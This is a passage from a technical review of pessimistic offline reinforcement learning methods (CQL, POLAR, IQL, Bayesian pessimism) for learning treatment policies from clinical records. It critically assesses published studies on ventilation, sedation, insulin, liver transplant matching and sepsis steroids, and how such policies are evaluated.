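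The reductions add up over a sequence of decisions, so an α that looks mild for one decision can be severe for a long stay in intensive care. If a policy always chooses a dose with a 20% propensity, its estimated value falls by 4α at each decision. Over 20 decisions with a discount factor of 0.99, the total reduction is 73α, or 73 percentage points of survival when α = 0.01.

The proof requires μ to stay close to the policy as the policy changes. If μ put all its weight on dose A, the formula would raise the estimated values of B and C by α each, so a policy that then switched to C would have an inflated value. Kumar and colleagues show that the bound still holds if the policy changes slowly enough during training, so they set a low learning rate for the policy.

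α must also exceed a threshold to offset chance errors in the target. This threshold falls as records accumulate, but it rises without limit as the policy approaches the clinicians' own, because the penalty shrinks to zero while the chance errors remain.

A simpler version omits the loss's second term and subtracts αμ(a)/β(a), which gives a lower bound for every dose. In the example, its shifts are −0.004, −0.035 and −0.667. Each is α lower than with both terms, so the ranking at a single decision stays the same, but over a sequence of decisions the simpler version undervalues even the clinicians' own policy. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes it as too conservative.

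Kumar and colleagues compared predicted values with true ones on three datasets from a simulated one-legged robot, where they could run each learned policy. CQL's predictions were too low by 7 to 43 points, and the simpler version's were too low by 23 to 157. Taking the lowest estimate from 20 separately trained networks, a common safeguard, still overestimated by about 2,500 points on one dataset and 885,000 on another. A method that only constrained the policy also overestimated, by 4 to 1,399 points. Constraining the policy keeps rare actions out of the target, but the network can still generalise badly and assign them high values. The experiment supports the bound for neural networks, but only on one simulated robot. The proofs cover tables, linear models and some networks, and Kumar and colleagues left a rigorous analysis of deep networks for later.

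### Proportions instead of patient numbers

CQL's penalty depends on the share of patients who received a dose, not their number. Dose C gets the same penalty whether it has 5 patients out of 1,000 or 5,000 out of a million, although 5,000 patients would be ample evidence. The theory lets the analyst compensate by reducing α as the data grow, but a single α applies to every state, including those with few records.

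The penalty is also largest where clinicians vary most. If they spread patients evenly over 25 doses, CQL lowers the estimated value of a policy that always chooses one of those doses by 24α. If 90% of patients receive the same dose, the reduction for a policy that always chooses that dose is only 0.11α. An even spread of doses gives good overlap, so CQL most heavily penalises recommending a single dose in the states where the data are best suited to comparing doses.

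This may help explain a result in *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), where CQL's performance on two simulated robots fell as the data contained more random actions. Those datasets also contained fewer expert actions, so the penalty may not be the only cause. The paper addresses the problem by changing the penalty so that the learned value is closer to the true one.

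CQL's performance also depends on details outside the formula. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) improved CQL's results significantly by sampling 50 actions instead of 10 for the first term, lowering the policy's learning rate and changing the network's activation function. Removing one way of keeping actions within their permitted range cut performance by 17%. With 25 fixed dose combinations, the computer can sum over all of them exactly, so it doesn't need to sample actions, but the learning rate and network design still matter.

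### Penalising the reward in a model of the patient

Model-based methods first learn a model of how patients change under treatment and then use it to search for a good policy. Without a penalty, the search would favour treatments whose benefits the model overestimates. MOPO, which Tianhe Yu and colleagues published in 2020, subtracts a measure of the model's uncertainty from the reward.

*POLAR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapts this approach to dynamic treatment regimes, in which the rule for each decision can use the patient's whole history. Most reinforcement learning uses only a summary of the present state, which may leave out how the patient responded to earlier doses.

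POLAR estimates a separate model for each decision k, which predicts the patient's next state from the history h and the action a. It then replaces the estimated reward r̂ with

r̃ₖ(h, a) = r̂ₖ(h, a) − cₖ Γₖ(h, a),

where Γ measures uncertainty and c sets the degree of pessimism. The algorithm repeatedly calculates Q-values under this modified reward and raises the probability of actions with high values.

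The theory requires Γ to be an upper bound on the difference between the predicted and true distributions of the next state. Zhang and colleagues measure this difference by adding up the absolute gaps in probability over all possible next states, so it lies between 0 and 2. A difference of 0.1 can change the expected future reward by at most 0.1 times the largest reward still obtainable. Setting c to that largest reward therefore makes the penalty large enough to cover the model's error.

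They give two ways to calculate Γ. The first assumes that the next state is a linear function of features φ(h, a), such as measurements and doses, plus noise. Γ is then proportional to

√( φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ ), with Λ = Σᵢ φᵢφᵢᵀ + λI,

where the sum runs over the recorded patients and λ is the strength of a ridge penalty. If the features only indicate which dose a patient received and λ is zero, this is one over the square root of the number of patients on the dose: 0.033 for dose A, 0.103 for B and 0.447 for C. With a hundred times as many patients in the same proportions, all three figures would fall to a tenth, whereas CQL's penalties would stay the same.

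The second way uses a Gaussian process, a flexible model that assumes similar patients on similar doses have similar outcomes. Its uncertainty is small near recorded cases and grows with distance from them.

If Γ is a valid bound for every history and action, POLAR's regret is at most a weighted sum of the Γ values for the histories and actions that occur under the best policy, plus an error from the policy search. As with Pessimistic Policy Learning, poor data on other policies do not weaken this guarantee. For the linear model with K decisions and n patients, the part of the bound that depends on the data is of order K²√(log n / n). Zhang and colleagues prove that no method can achieve a better order than K²/√n in the worst case. The number of patients needed for a given regret therefore grows with the fourth power of the number of decisions, so going from 3 decisions to 12 would take about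 256 times as many patients. The Gaussian process model usually needs even more data.

### POLAR in simulation and on sepsis records

The simulation had three decisions, each between two treatments. Simulated clinicians chose the better treatment with probability 0.95, 0.75 or 0.55, and datasets ranged from 50 to 20,000 patients. Zhang and colleagues tried penalties c from 0 to 100.

When clinicians nearly always chose the better treatment, every positive penalty did better than none, regardless of the number of patients. When they chose almost evenly, small penalties did best and large ones made the policy worse, especially in small datasets. In the middle case with 200 patients, c = 50 gave the best policy, and both c = 0 and c = 100 did worse. The differences faded as the datasets grew, because Γ shrinks with more data.

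In small datasets, POLAR also outperformed five other methods, including MOPO and a network trained by double Q-learning. Those two were at a disadvantage because they assume that patients respond in the same way at every stage, and the simulated patients did not. A standard Q-learning method for treatment regimes matched POLAR at 100,000 patients. The simulated patients followed the linear model that POLAR assumed, but POLAR still did best when it used a Gaussian process instead.

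For the clinical test, Zhang and colleagues used the first three decisions for 16,265 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, with the usual 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. The reward was the negative of the SOFA score, which measures organ failure, so the policy aimed to reduce organ failure and did not directly target survival. They split the patients in half 200 times, trained on one half and estimated the policy's value on the other by importance sampling, a form of inverse propensity weighting. POLAR had a higher estimated value than the four comparison methods. Penalties of 5, 10 and 20 improved on no penalty, 20 did best, and 50 made the policy worse.

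This is modest evidence. The score for c = 20 is the highest of several estimates, so the optimiser's curse affects it too. The 200 splits reuse the same patients, so averaging over them removes chance variation from the split but not from the sample. The weighting also leaves few patients to estimate from, because few match the policy at all three decisions when each has 25 options.

Physicians used little vasopressor at the first decision and more later, and POLAR's recommendations followed this pattern. The standard Q-learning method recommended dangerously large vasopressor doses at the first decision. MOPO recommended nearly the same mix of doses at all three decisions.

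### Implicit Q-learning

CQL has to calculate values for doses that clinicians did not give in order to push them down. Ilya Kostrikov, Ashvin Nair and Sergey Levine proposed implicit Q-learning (IQL) in 2021 to avoid using such values at all. IQL trains a second function, V(s), on the Q-values of recorded decisions only, and uses it in the target:

y = r + γV(s′).

V(s) is an expectile, a kind of average that gives more weight to higher values. It minimises the squared difference between Q(s, a) and V(s), with a weight of τ when the Q-value is above V(s) and 1 − τ when it is below. With τ = 0.5, V(s) is the ordinary average. As τ approaches 1, V(s) approaches the highest value among the recorded doses.

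In the three-dose example, the highest estimate is 1.00, which ordinary Q-learning would pass back to earlier decisions. The average over clinicians' choices is 0.804. The expectile is 0.820 with τ = 0.9 and 0.868 with τ = 0.99. Dose C's perfect record has little influence because only five patients in a thousand contribute to it. The analyst then trains a policy to imitate the recorded decisions, giving more weight to those whose Q-value is above V(s).

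Implicit Q-learning (IQL) keeps extrapolated values out of the target, but it does not measure uncertainty. A higher expectile τ lets the policy improve more on the clinicians' decisions but also gives more weight to lucky results from rare doses. With a low τ, the policy does little more than copy the clinicians.

### A penalty for distance from other patients

*From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* introduces Geometric Pessimism, which adds a penalty to IQL. The method represents each recorded decision as a point whose coordinates are the patient's normalised measurements and the dose, then calculates each point's average distance to its 10 nearest neighbours. The 30% of decisions with the smallest average distances get no penalty. For the rest, the algorithm converts the excess distance to a standardised score U and subtracts λU from the reward, where λ rises with U. A score of 1 lowers the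 reward by 1.25 times the base penalty, and a score of 3 lowers it by 4.9 times the base penalty.

The method calculates these penalties once, before training, so it runs as fast as plain IQL. CQL, by contrast, has to evaluate unseen actions at every training step.

The paper justifies the penalty with a smoothness argument. It assumes that the true and learned Q-values each change by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance, and that the learned value is nearly right at every recorded decision. The learned value's error at a new point is then at most a small constant plus a multiple of the distance to the nearest recorded decision. Subtracting a large enough multiple of this distance from the learned value therefore gives a lower bound on the true value, up to that small constant.

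This argument does not apply to the algorithm, because it concerns decisions outside the data and the algorithm penalises only recorded decisions, whose distance to the data is zero. The argument also assumes that the learned values are accurate at every recorded decision, which can be false. All five patients on dose C survived, so a survival rate of 100% fits their records perfectly, but the true rate may be lower.

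On the MIMIC-III sepsis data, the paper compared IQL with and without the penalty.

| Measure | IQL | With distance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with clinicians, all steps | 68.7% | 64.2% |
| Agreement with clinicians, last few steps | 75.0% | 86.4% |
| Estimated gain in Q-value over clinicians | −0.017 | +0.014 |

The 86.4% that the paper emphasises is the share of the last few decisions on which the policy matched the clinicians, whether the patient then recovered or died. It is not a survival rate. The paper argues that clinicians' final decisions are usually sound in both cases, because they either prepare a stable patient for discharge or respond to a crisis. Even if they are, matching them is not evidence that the policy would improve outcomes.

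The gain in Q-value is no better as evidence, because it comes from the model that the policy relies on. The two Q-values also aren't strictly comparable, since one model learned from the original rewards and the other from penalised ones. In tests on three simulated robots, where performance could be measured directly, the penalty made a clear difference to only one, raising its average score from 80 to 99. That gap is a little under two standard errors, because each method had five training runs and plain IQL's scores varied widely.

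### Bayesian pessimism

A Bayesian analyst can derive the penalty from the range of models that remain plausible after seeing the data. Zhou, Qi and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Pessimism in Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, start with a prior over the parameters w of an outcome model and calculate their posterior distribution. They then take a region that contains, say, 95% of the posterior probability. The lower bound for a dose is the lowest prediction that any parameters in the region give:

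f_L(s, a) = min f(s, a, w) over all w in the region.

The policy picks the dose with the highest lower bound. All the lower bounds come from the same parameter region, so if that region contains the true parameters, the bounds hold for every patient and dose at once.

A prior is useful for dose C because all five patients survived, which makes the usual standard error zero and would put the ordinary lower confidence bound at 100%. With a prior that treats all survival rates as equally likely, C's posterior mean is 86% with a standard deviation of 12 points. Under a normal approximation with three parameters, the 95% region extends 2.8 standard deviations in each direction, so the lower bounds are 76% for dose A, 72% for B and 51% for C.

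When there are several decisions, Zhou and colleagues work backwards. They calculate lower bounds for the last decision, then use each patient's highest bound as the outcome when they fit the model for the previous decision. The earlier model is therefore fitted to a cautious value instead of an inflated maximum. The regret guarantee resembles those of the other pessimistic methods. It holds in large samples and assumes that the model has the right form. Zhou and colleagues leave the effect of a wrong model to future research.

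The Bayesian method is meant to avoid tuning the penalty. In its developers' simulations, an earlier method, pessimistic value iteration, was very sensitive to the constant that multiplies its penalty. It did better than ordinary Q-learning when the data were lopsided but over-penalised when coverage was good. The Bayesian method did well in both situations with a fixed confidence level of 90% or 95%.

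Some of the tuning may have moved to the choice of how many random draws to take. For complex models, Zhou and colleagues can't find the lowest prediction exactly, so they draw random parameters from the posterior, discard those outside the region and use the lowest remaining prediction. In a linear model with 100 parameters, the exact bound lies 11 standard deviations below the mean prediction, but the lowest of 1,000 draws is typically only about 3.2 below it, and the lowest of 10,000 about 3.9. The number of draws then determines the degree of pessimism more than the confidence level does. This is compatible with their finding that results were not very sensitive to the number of draws, because the minimum changes so slowly as draws are added.

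They also tested the method on MIMIC-III with one and two decisions, again using negative SOFA scores as the reward. The method's estimated reward was higher than those of CQL and the same model without pessimism. But the comparison with CQL is weak, because CQL depends heavily on α and they ran it at a software package's default settings. The learned policy mostly recommended no vasopressor, as physicians did, but it tended to give either no fluid or the maximum, whereas physicians used a range of amounts.

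### When the measure of uncertainty is wrong

Each method uses a different stand-in for the error it is meant to guard against.

| Method | What counts as uncertain | What the analyst must set | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | A dose that is rarer among clinicians than under μ | α, in the units of the reward | Penalises a minority treatment even with thousands of patients |
| POLAR | A wide error bound on the patient's next state | c and the form of the model | The bound is too narrow if the model has the wrong form |
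| IQL | Nothing, but it ignores doses nobody gave | τ | Lucky outcomes of recorded doses still count |
| Geometric Pessimism | A recorded decision far from its neighbours | λ, the number of neighbours and the scale of each measurement | Misses small differences that matter clinically |
| Bayesian pessimism | Predictions that vary across plausible parameters | Prior, confidence level and number of draws | All the plausible parameters share the same mistake |

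When the model has the wrong form, like the straight line fitted to a peaked response in the earlier example, POLAR's linear uncertainty measure and a Bayesian linear model would be no safer than an ordinary standard error. With enough patients, both would show almost no uncertainty at the highest dose. A Gaussian process could follow the peak if some patients had received doses beyond it. CQL does not require a measure of model uncertainty, but in that example it would penalise the highest dose no more than any other, because all doses were equally common.

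Measuring support by distance can make a rare dose for a common type of patient look well supported, unless the analyst gives the dose more weight. With 40 independent normalised measurements, two randomly chosen patients are typically about 9 units apart, and a one-unit difference in dose adds less than 1% to that distance.

If the penalty is too small, the policy again chooses overestimated treatments, and if it is too large, the policy copies common practice. The simulations are little help in judging the harm from too large a penalty. In POLAR's simulation, clinicians chose the better treatment more than half the time in every setting, and in those of Zhou and colleagues they followed the best policy at least half the time. Favouring common treatments therefore usually pushed the policy towards the right choice, but it would not do so where most clinicians choose the worse treatment.

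## What conservative Q-learning has shown on clinical records

Several teams have used conservative Q-learning (CQL) to learn treatment policies from hospital records, and they typically report that the policy has a higher estimated value than the clinicians' own decisions. This alone doesn't show that CQL's penalty on poorly supported treatments helped. Ordinary Q-learning might have scored as high or higher on the same data, because it lacks the penalty meant to remove inflated values. Researchers have to train the same model with and without the penalty to find out what it does.

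Most of the teams estimated policy value by fitted Q-evaluation. This method learns Q-values from the records much as Q-learning does, but its target uses the value of the treatment the policy would give next instead of the highest value available. It therefore avoids picking the largest of several noisy estimates, but it must still extrapolate when the policy chooses a treatment that clinicians rarely gave.

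### Ventilator settings with and without the penalty

One of the earliest studies has the clearest comparison. In *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2023) trained DeepVent on the records of ventilated patients in MIMIC-III, the Boston database also used to develop the AI Clinician. The records covered each patient's first 72 hours on a ventilator in four-hour steps. At each step, the system chose one of seven levels for each of tidal volume, oxygen concentration and PEEP (the pressure left after breathing out), giving 343 possible combinations. The reward was +1 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −1 otherwise, with smaller rewards along the way for changes in a severity score.

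The team compared DeepVent, which uses conservative Q-learning (CQL), with double Q-learning. Both systems used the same software, learning rate and discount factor, but CQL added a penalty with a weight α of 0.1. Differences between their recommendations therefore probably come from the penalty.

| Setting | Usual practice | DeepVent | Double Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEEP, cmH₂O | Starts at 5 | Mostly 0–5 | Spread over all levels, up to 15 |
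| Tidal volume, ml per kg of ideal weight | 4–8 | Mostly 2.5–7.5 | Often above 15 |
| Oxygen concentration | Often 35–50% or above 55% | Same ranges as physicians | Often in ranges physicians rarely used |

Tidal volumes above 15 ml/kg are dangerous because they can overstretch and injure the lungs. Kondrup and colleagues plot how often each system chose each setting without giving percentages, so the direction of the difference is clear but not its exact size.

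Double Q-learning's average value estimate was above 1, although no patient's total reward for survival can exceed 1. The average was higher still for unusual patients, the quarter or so who had at least one measurement in the top or bottom 1% when ventilation began. DeepVent's average estimate stayed below 1 and barely changed for these patients. The study had no external validation, since even the unusual patients came from the same database as the rest.

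Kondrup and colleagues conclude that double Q-learning overestimated the settings it recommended. But their figures come from fitted Q-evaluation, which they ran on both policies, so the figures show only that the evaluation model overestimated those settings. The double Q-learning network may well have made the same mistake, since it learned from the same records. Because the estimates include impossible values, they also can't show how much worse the double Q-learning policy was.

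The comparison with physicians is less informative. Their average return was 0.502, and DeepVent's estimated value was 0.743. A model that simply imitated physicians had an estimated value of 0.572, so almost a third of the apparent gain is present with imitation alone. Some of that third may come from the change of method, because the physicians' figure is an average of actual outcomes and the other two are estimates.

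DeepVent's time horizon is also a problem. Tuning selected a discount factor of 0.75, so at the first decision for a patient ventilated for the full 72 hours, the reward for survival is discounted to less than 1% of its full value. DeepVent's early recommendations must therefore have depended mostly on the severity score. The printed formula rewards a rise in that score, which would mean a sicker patient, but this may be a misprint.

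### Waking from anaesthesia

As patients wake from general anaesthesia, clinicians must judge when to stop supporting their breathing. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2023), in *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning model for ventilation control*, used CQL to decide every second whether to ventilate. They had data on 14,306 operations at a hospital in Seoul and 406 at a second Korean hospital, and kept 2,146 of the Seoul operations for testing. The reward penalised low blood oxygen, pauses in breathing, and rises of more than 20% in heart rate, blood pressure or airway pressure.

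The team trained 300 models and chose the one whose estimated value had the highest lower confidence bound. They then compared the lower bound for this policy with the upper bound for clinicians, on a scale where 0 is the average in the original hospital's data.

| Hospital | Policy, lower bound | Clinicians, upper bound | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, test cases | 0.185 | −0.406 | 0.591 |
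| Second hospital | 0.506 | 0.154 | 0.352 |

The policy's and the clinicians' estimated values were both higher at the second hospital, but the gap between them was smaller. The second hospital's data weren't used to choose among the 300 models, so luck in that choice can't explain the remaining gap, though errors in the fitted Q-evaluation could.

Lee, Yoon and colleagues also found that patients were unstable for longer when clinicians departed from the policy for longer. The rank correlation was 0.25 in Seoul and 0.22 at the second hospital. But both durations were measured in seconds, and waking took from 2 to 20 minutes. A slow awakening leaves more time for both departures from the policy and instability, so the two would tend to rise together even if the policy's advice were useless.

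The main article reports no version without the penalty. The penalty probably had less effect here than in DeepVent, because there were only two actions and clinicians routinely used both.

### Dexmedetomidine against delirium

Many patients in intensive care develop delirium, a fluctuating state of confusion. The sedative dexmedetomidine may help prevent it, but guidelines don't settle the dose. Lee, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium*, trained a CQL policy on 2,416 patients in Seoul and tested it on 270 in Salzburg. The policy chose a dose every six hours, from 0 to 1.5 micrograms per kilogram per hour in steps of 0.1. The reward was −1 when delirium occurred and +1 at the end of a stay without it.

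They evaluated the policy by fitted Q-evaluation and by a form of inverse propensity weighting. They also evaluated random dosing.

| Data and method | Clinicians | CQL policy (95% interval) | Random dosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, fitted Q-evaluation | −0.051 | 0.390 (0.361 to 0.420) | 0.137 |
| Seoul, weighting | 0.283 | −0.475 (−3.197 to 1.222) | −0.111 |
| Salzburg, fitted Q-evaluation | −0.436 | 0.186 (0.139 to 0.236) | −0.539 |
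| Salzburg, weighting | −0.251 | 0.923 (0.005 to 2.667) | −0.226 |

In Seoul, the two methods disagree about whether the policy is better than the clinicians. The weighted estimate is almost useless because it contains only as much information as about three of the 2,531 admissions would. In Salzburg, it contains as much as eight of the 274 admissions would, and its interval extends well beyond 1, the highest possible return.

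The narrow intervals from fitted Q-evaluation are misleading as well. In Seoul, 68% of admissions ended without delirium, and the average admission lasted about 17 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the clinicians' average return should be a little under 0.3, which matches the weighted estimate of 0.283. The fitted Q-evaluation estimate was −0.051. That error of about a third of a point is large relative to the policy's claimed advantage of 0.44. Across the five subsets of patients used for testing, the fitted Q-evaluation estimate for clinicians ranged from −0.570 to 0.436, while the weighted estimate stayed between 0.270 and 0.292. Fitted Q-evaluation also gave a higher estimated return for random dosing than for the clinicians' dosing.

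The Salzburg test also lacked three of the 35 patient measurements, and the team had to identify delirium from prescriptions alone. By that definition, 61% of admissions involved delirium, nearly twice the share in Seoul. Lee, Chung and colleagues say the policy needs further evaluation on larger datasets before any prospective study.

The policy recommended about half as much of the drug as clinicians gave. Clinicians had given higher doses to the patients who became delirious (0.236 on average, against 0.153 for the others), perhaps because those patients were already agitated. This difference could make the drug appear harmful in a model's estimates even if it was not.

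The penalty may also have contributed, because it was much stronger than DeepVent's. The printed loss gives it a weight of 1, with final rewards on the same scale. Suppose clinicians gave one dose to 90% of similar patients and another to 10%. If the Q-values were stored in a table, the less common dose would rank first only if its estimated value were at least 2.2 points higher, which is more than the 2-point gap between certain delirium and certain avoidance of it. With a weight of 0.1, the required advantage would be 0.22 points, or 11 percentage points of risk. A neural network won't follow this calculation exactly, but it suggests that a policy trained with a weight of 1 would rarely recommend anything except the most common dose. If that dose was often zero, the average recommendation would be low.

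The main article contains no results for a smaller weight or for none, so it can't show which explanation is right.

### Insulin after heart surgery

Blood glucose often rises after heart surgery, and too much insulin can lower it dangerously. In *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained a system called GLUCOSE to set the hourly insulin dose during the first day. They used 5,228 patients from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database, for training and 920 for testing. Another 649 patients came from eICU, which covers many American hospitals.

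The system was cautious in other ways besides the CQL penalty. The dose was capped at 10 units an hour, which clinicians had exceeded only 2.3% of the time, and the system lost reward in proportion to the square of the dose. It also learned the whole range of likely outcomes for each dose, not only the average. That range describes how much patients' responses vary, which is different from how little data there is.

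The researchers trained 200 models and kept the one with the highest lower confidence bound in the test data.

| Data | GLUCOSE, estimated value | Clinicians | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, test patients | 0.00 | −1.29 | 1.29 |
| Other hospitals | −0.63 | −1.02 | 0.39 |

The advantage at the other hospitals was less than a third as large. Some of the drop may be due to the optimiser's curse, because the team had also used the Boston test patients to choose the best of the 200 models. The hospitals and patients also differed. The team had to leave out 4,838 eICU patients with unclear medication records, several times as many as it kept.

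The reward also affects how clinicians score. It is highest for glucose between 140 and 180 mg/dL and falls steadily below that. Keeping a patient at 110 lowers the score by 0.31 points an hour, although anything from 70 to 180 counts as appropriate control in the study. GLUCOSE and clinicians disagreed most at around 140, where clinicians had given about 6 units and the system recommended less than 2. Clinicians who aimed for a lower glucose level would score badly even if they achieved it.

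Unlike the other teams, Desman and colleagues asked doctors to judge the doses. Two endocrinologists saw the full record of the day for 20 patients and wrote down the doses they would have given. GLUCOSE's doses differed from theirs by an average of 0.90 units an hour in Boston and 1.90 at the other hospitals, compared with 1.97 and 2.24 for the doses patients actually received. Six other clinicians also proposed doses for the same patients, and these were not significantly closer to the endocrinologists' doses, or further from them, than GLUCOSE's were. Two other doctors, both in intensive care, then rated all the dosing plans without knowing who had written them. They rated GLUCOSE's plans at least as safe, effective and acceptable as the human ones.

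These ratings don't depend on fitted Q-evaluation, so they are better evidence that the doses are reasonable. But the raters saw no doses from an unpenalised version, so the ratings can't show that the penalty made the doses reasonable. The dose limit and the reward might have produced reasonable doses without the penalty.

### Matching donor livers to patients

When a hospital is offered a donor liver, doctors must decide whether to accept it for a particular patient or wait for a better match. Melehy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Liver transplant donor-recipient matching with offline reinforcement learning*, used the American transplant registry to learn a policy with three actions: transplant, wait, or remove the patient from the waiting list. They analysed 43,595 patients and held out a fifth of them. The final reward was +1 for a successful transplant or a recovery without one, −1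 for death or becoming too ill while waiting, and −4 if the new liver failed or the patient died within a year of the transplant. Waiting earned reward when the patient's disease severity score fell and lost reward when it rose. Declining a liver earned a bonus of 1 if that liver later failed and 0.25 if hospitals discarded it.

Melehy and colleagues tested penalty weights (α) of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and chose 0.1. A weight of 0 removes the penalty, which leaves ordinary double Q-learning. They report signs of overestimation at weights below 0.1 and of underfitting at weights above it. The sign of overestimation was that the training error levelled off while the average estimated value kept diverging. The main article doesn't report how well the policies performed at each weight, so a reader can't tell whether the unpenalised version would have made worse decisions.

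Melehy and colleagues compared the policy's decisions with what happened to the held-out patients, rather than relying on a value estimate. The table includes two of their comparison models, one trained to imitate doctors' decisions and one trained to predict whether a transplant would fail.

| Measure | CQL | Imitation | Failure prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed transplants where it rejected the actual match | 73% | 65% | 72% |
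| Successful transplant patients who still got a liver | 93% | 80% | 78% |
| Patients who died or became too ill waiting, but got a liver | 47% | 11% | 59% |
| Transplants performed | 6,927 | 2,805 | 8,916 |

Doctors had performed 5,334 transplants on these patients. The last three rows are hard to interpret, because the policy could give the same liver to several patients, and nobody knows how a transplant that never took place would have gone. In a stricter test that used each liver only once, the policy still assigned livers to 7,382 patients, including some livers that hospitals had discarded. Melehy and colleagues acknowledge that even in this test, the supply of livers was far less restricted than in reality.

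The transplants that did take place provide better evidence. Patients lived longer after transplants the policy would have approved than after those it would have rejected, including among patients an existing risk score classed as high-risk. The policy's decisions therefore separate good matches from bad ones to some extent, but the comparison doesn't show whether the penalty contributed to this.

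"Support" also means less in this study because the registry records which liver a patient received but not which offers doctors declined. Melehy and colleagues therefore assumed that, at each earlier point, doctors had turned down a randomly chosen liver of the right blood type that was available around that time. CQL's assessment of a decision depends on how often doctors made it in similar situations, but about seven in eight of the decisions in this dataset involve an assumed offer.

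### Steroids and vasopressin in sepsis

Trials have given conflicting results on whether glucocorticoids, a class of steroids that reduce inflammation, help patients with sepsis. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, also used CQL, with a penalty weight of 0.5. They trained a policy on 3,070 patients from MIMIC-IV and tested it on 372 from eICU. Each day for up to a week, the policy chose a dose from none to more than 400 mg of hydrocortisone or its equivalent. The reward was +1 for survival and −1 for death, plus up to 0.15 a day for improvements in organ function and blood glucose.

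Fitted Q-evaluation gave the policy a value of 1.94 and clinicians' treatment 1.84 in the Boston data. In the eICU data, the values were 1.82 and 1.71. These values don't fit the stated reward. In the Boston data, 38.6% of patients died, so the average reward for survival or death was about 0.23. Adding the maximum bonus for every patient on all seven days would still give a total below 1.3. Unless the team rescaled the rewards without saying so, the evaluation greatly overestimates the clinicians' value, and a difference of 0.1 between two such estimates is weak evidence of a benefit.

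Zhang, Liang and colleagues also found that patients with higher expected returns survived more often. But those expected returns came from a model of the treatment that clinicians gave, so although the result shows that the model can predict which patients are likely to survive, it doesn't show that the policy would save more patients.

The policy gave steroids less often than clinicians did, especially in the eICU data, where it treated 22% of patients on the first day and clinicians treated 47%. The study had excluded patients with no record of receiving steroids, so its data contain little or no information about patients who never got them. The penalty doesn't prevent extrapolation to a stay without steroids, because it is applied to each day separately. Giving no steroid on a particular day is common in the data, so the penalty is small even if the policy withholds steroids for a patient's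 whole stay, which happened to hardly anyone in the records.

The main article includes no unpenalised version for comparison. A penalty could favour withholding steroids simply because that was a common choice on most days.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues also mention OVISS, a 2025 study in *JAMA* that used reinforcement learning to derive a rule for when to start vasopressin, one of the vasopressors, in patients with septic shock. The rule was evaluated on data from multiple hospitals. They don't mention CQL or any other form of pessimism in their brief description, so OVISS can't be counted as evidence for or against the penalty on that basis.

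### What the comparisons support

| Treatment | Patients, and external patients | Form of caution | Unpenalised version | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilator settings | Number not stated; none external | CQL, α = 0.1 | Yes, with results | Fitted Q-evaluation, comparison with usual settings |
| Ventilation after anaesthesia | 14,306 operations; 406 external | CQL | None in main article | Fitted Q-evaluation, correlation with instability |
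| Dexmedetomidine | 2,416; 270 external | CQL, α = 1 | None in main article | Fitted Q-evaluation, weighting |
| Insulin | 6,148; 649 external | CQL, maximum dose, penalty on large doses | None in main article | Fitted Q-evaluation, doctors' doses and ratings |
| Liver transplants | 43,595; none external | CQL, α = 0.1 | Yes, but main article gives no results by weight | Comparison with recorded outcomes |
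| Glucocorticoids | 3,070; 372 external | CQL, α = 0.5 | None in main article | Fitted Q-evaluation |

The ventilator and liver studies both found that Q-learning can produce inflated values on clinical records when it has no penalty or too small a one. Both used double Q-learning as the unpenalised version, so its correction for noise was not enough by itself to prevent the inflation. The ventilator study also found that the penalty kept recommendations away from extreme settings, as CQL's designers intended. This happened with neural networks, to which their proofs only partly apply.

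Neither study shows that patients would do better with the penalty. It pulls recommendations towards usual practice, whether or not that practice is right. In DeepVent, the pull led to tidal volumes that clinical studies support. It also led to a PEEP of 5 or less for most patients, although doctors usually choose a higher PEEP for acute respiratory distress syndrome.

A model that imitates clinicians would probably avoid extreme treatments too, so the case for CQL depends on whether it does better than imitation. It did in both studies, with an estimated value of 0.743 against 0.572 for ventilators and more failed transplants avoided for livers. But the ventilator estimates come from the same fitted Q-evaluation that gave double Q-learning an impossible value. In the liver study, a failure counted as avoided whenever the policy rejected the actual match, regardless of what would have happened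 to the patient instead.

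## How far retrospective and simulated tests can be trusted

Nearly all the evidence about learned treatment policies comes from old records. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) reviewed 50 healthcare studies of offline reinforcement learning published between 2016 and 2026. Of these, 45 tested the policy only on historical data, two used a simulator, and three ran a prospective trial with people.

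The two main methods of testing a policy on historical data are weighted importance sampling and fitted Q-evaluation. Weighted importance sampling uses real outcomes, but its estimate often depends on a few patients. Fitted Q-evaluation avoids this by using every patient, but its estimate depends on the accuracy of a model.

### Weighted importance sampling

Weighted importance sampling extends inverse propensity weighting to a sequence of decisions. Each patient's weight is a product over all their decisions,

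wᵢ = Πₖ π(aᵢₖ | sᵢₖ) / π_b(aᵢₖ | sᵢₖ),

where π is the policy under test and π_b is the behaviour policy. The estimated value is the weighted average of the patients' total rewards Gᵢ:

V̂ = Σ wᵢGᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

If the policy always recommends a single dose, the ratio is zero whenever the clinician gave a different one, so one disagreement removes the patient from the estimate. If clinicians choose the recommended dose 30% of the time, only 0.3⁵ = 0.24% of patients match the policy throughout five decisions. The usual sepsis set-up has up to 18 decisions, because it divides the 24 hours before the onset of sepsis and the 48 hours after it into four-hour steps, as *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026) describes. Over 18 decisions, about one patient in 2.6 billion would match throughout at 30% agreement, and only 15% of patients would at 90% agreement.

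The patients who do match rarely count equally. The effective sample size measures how many equally weighted patients would be as informative:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

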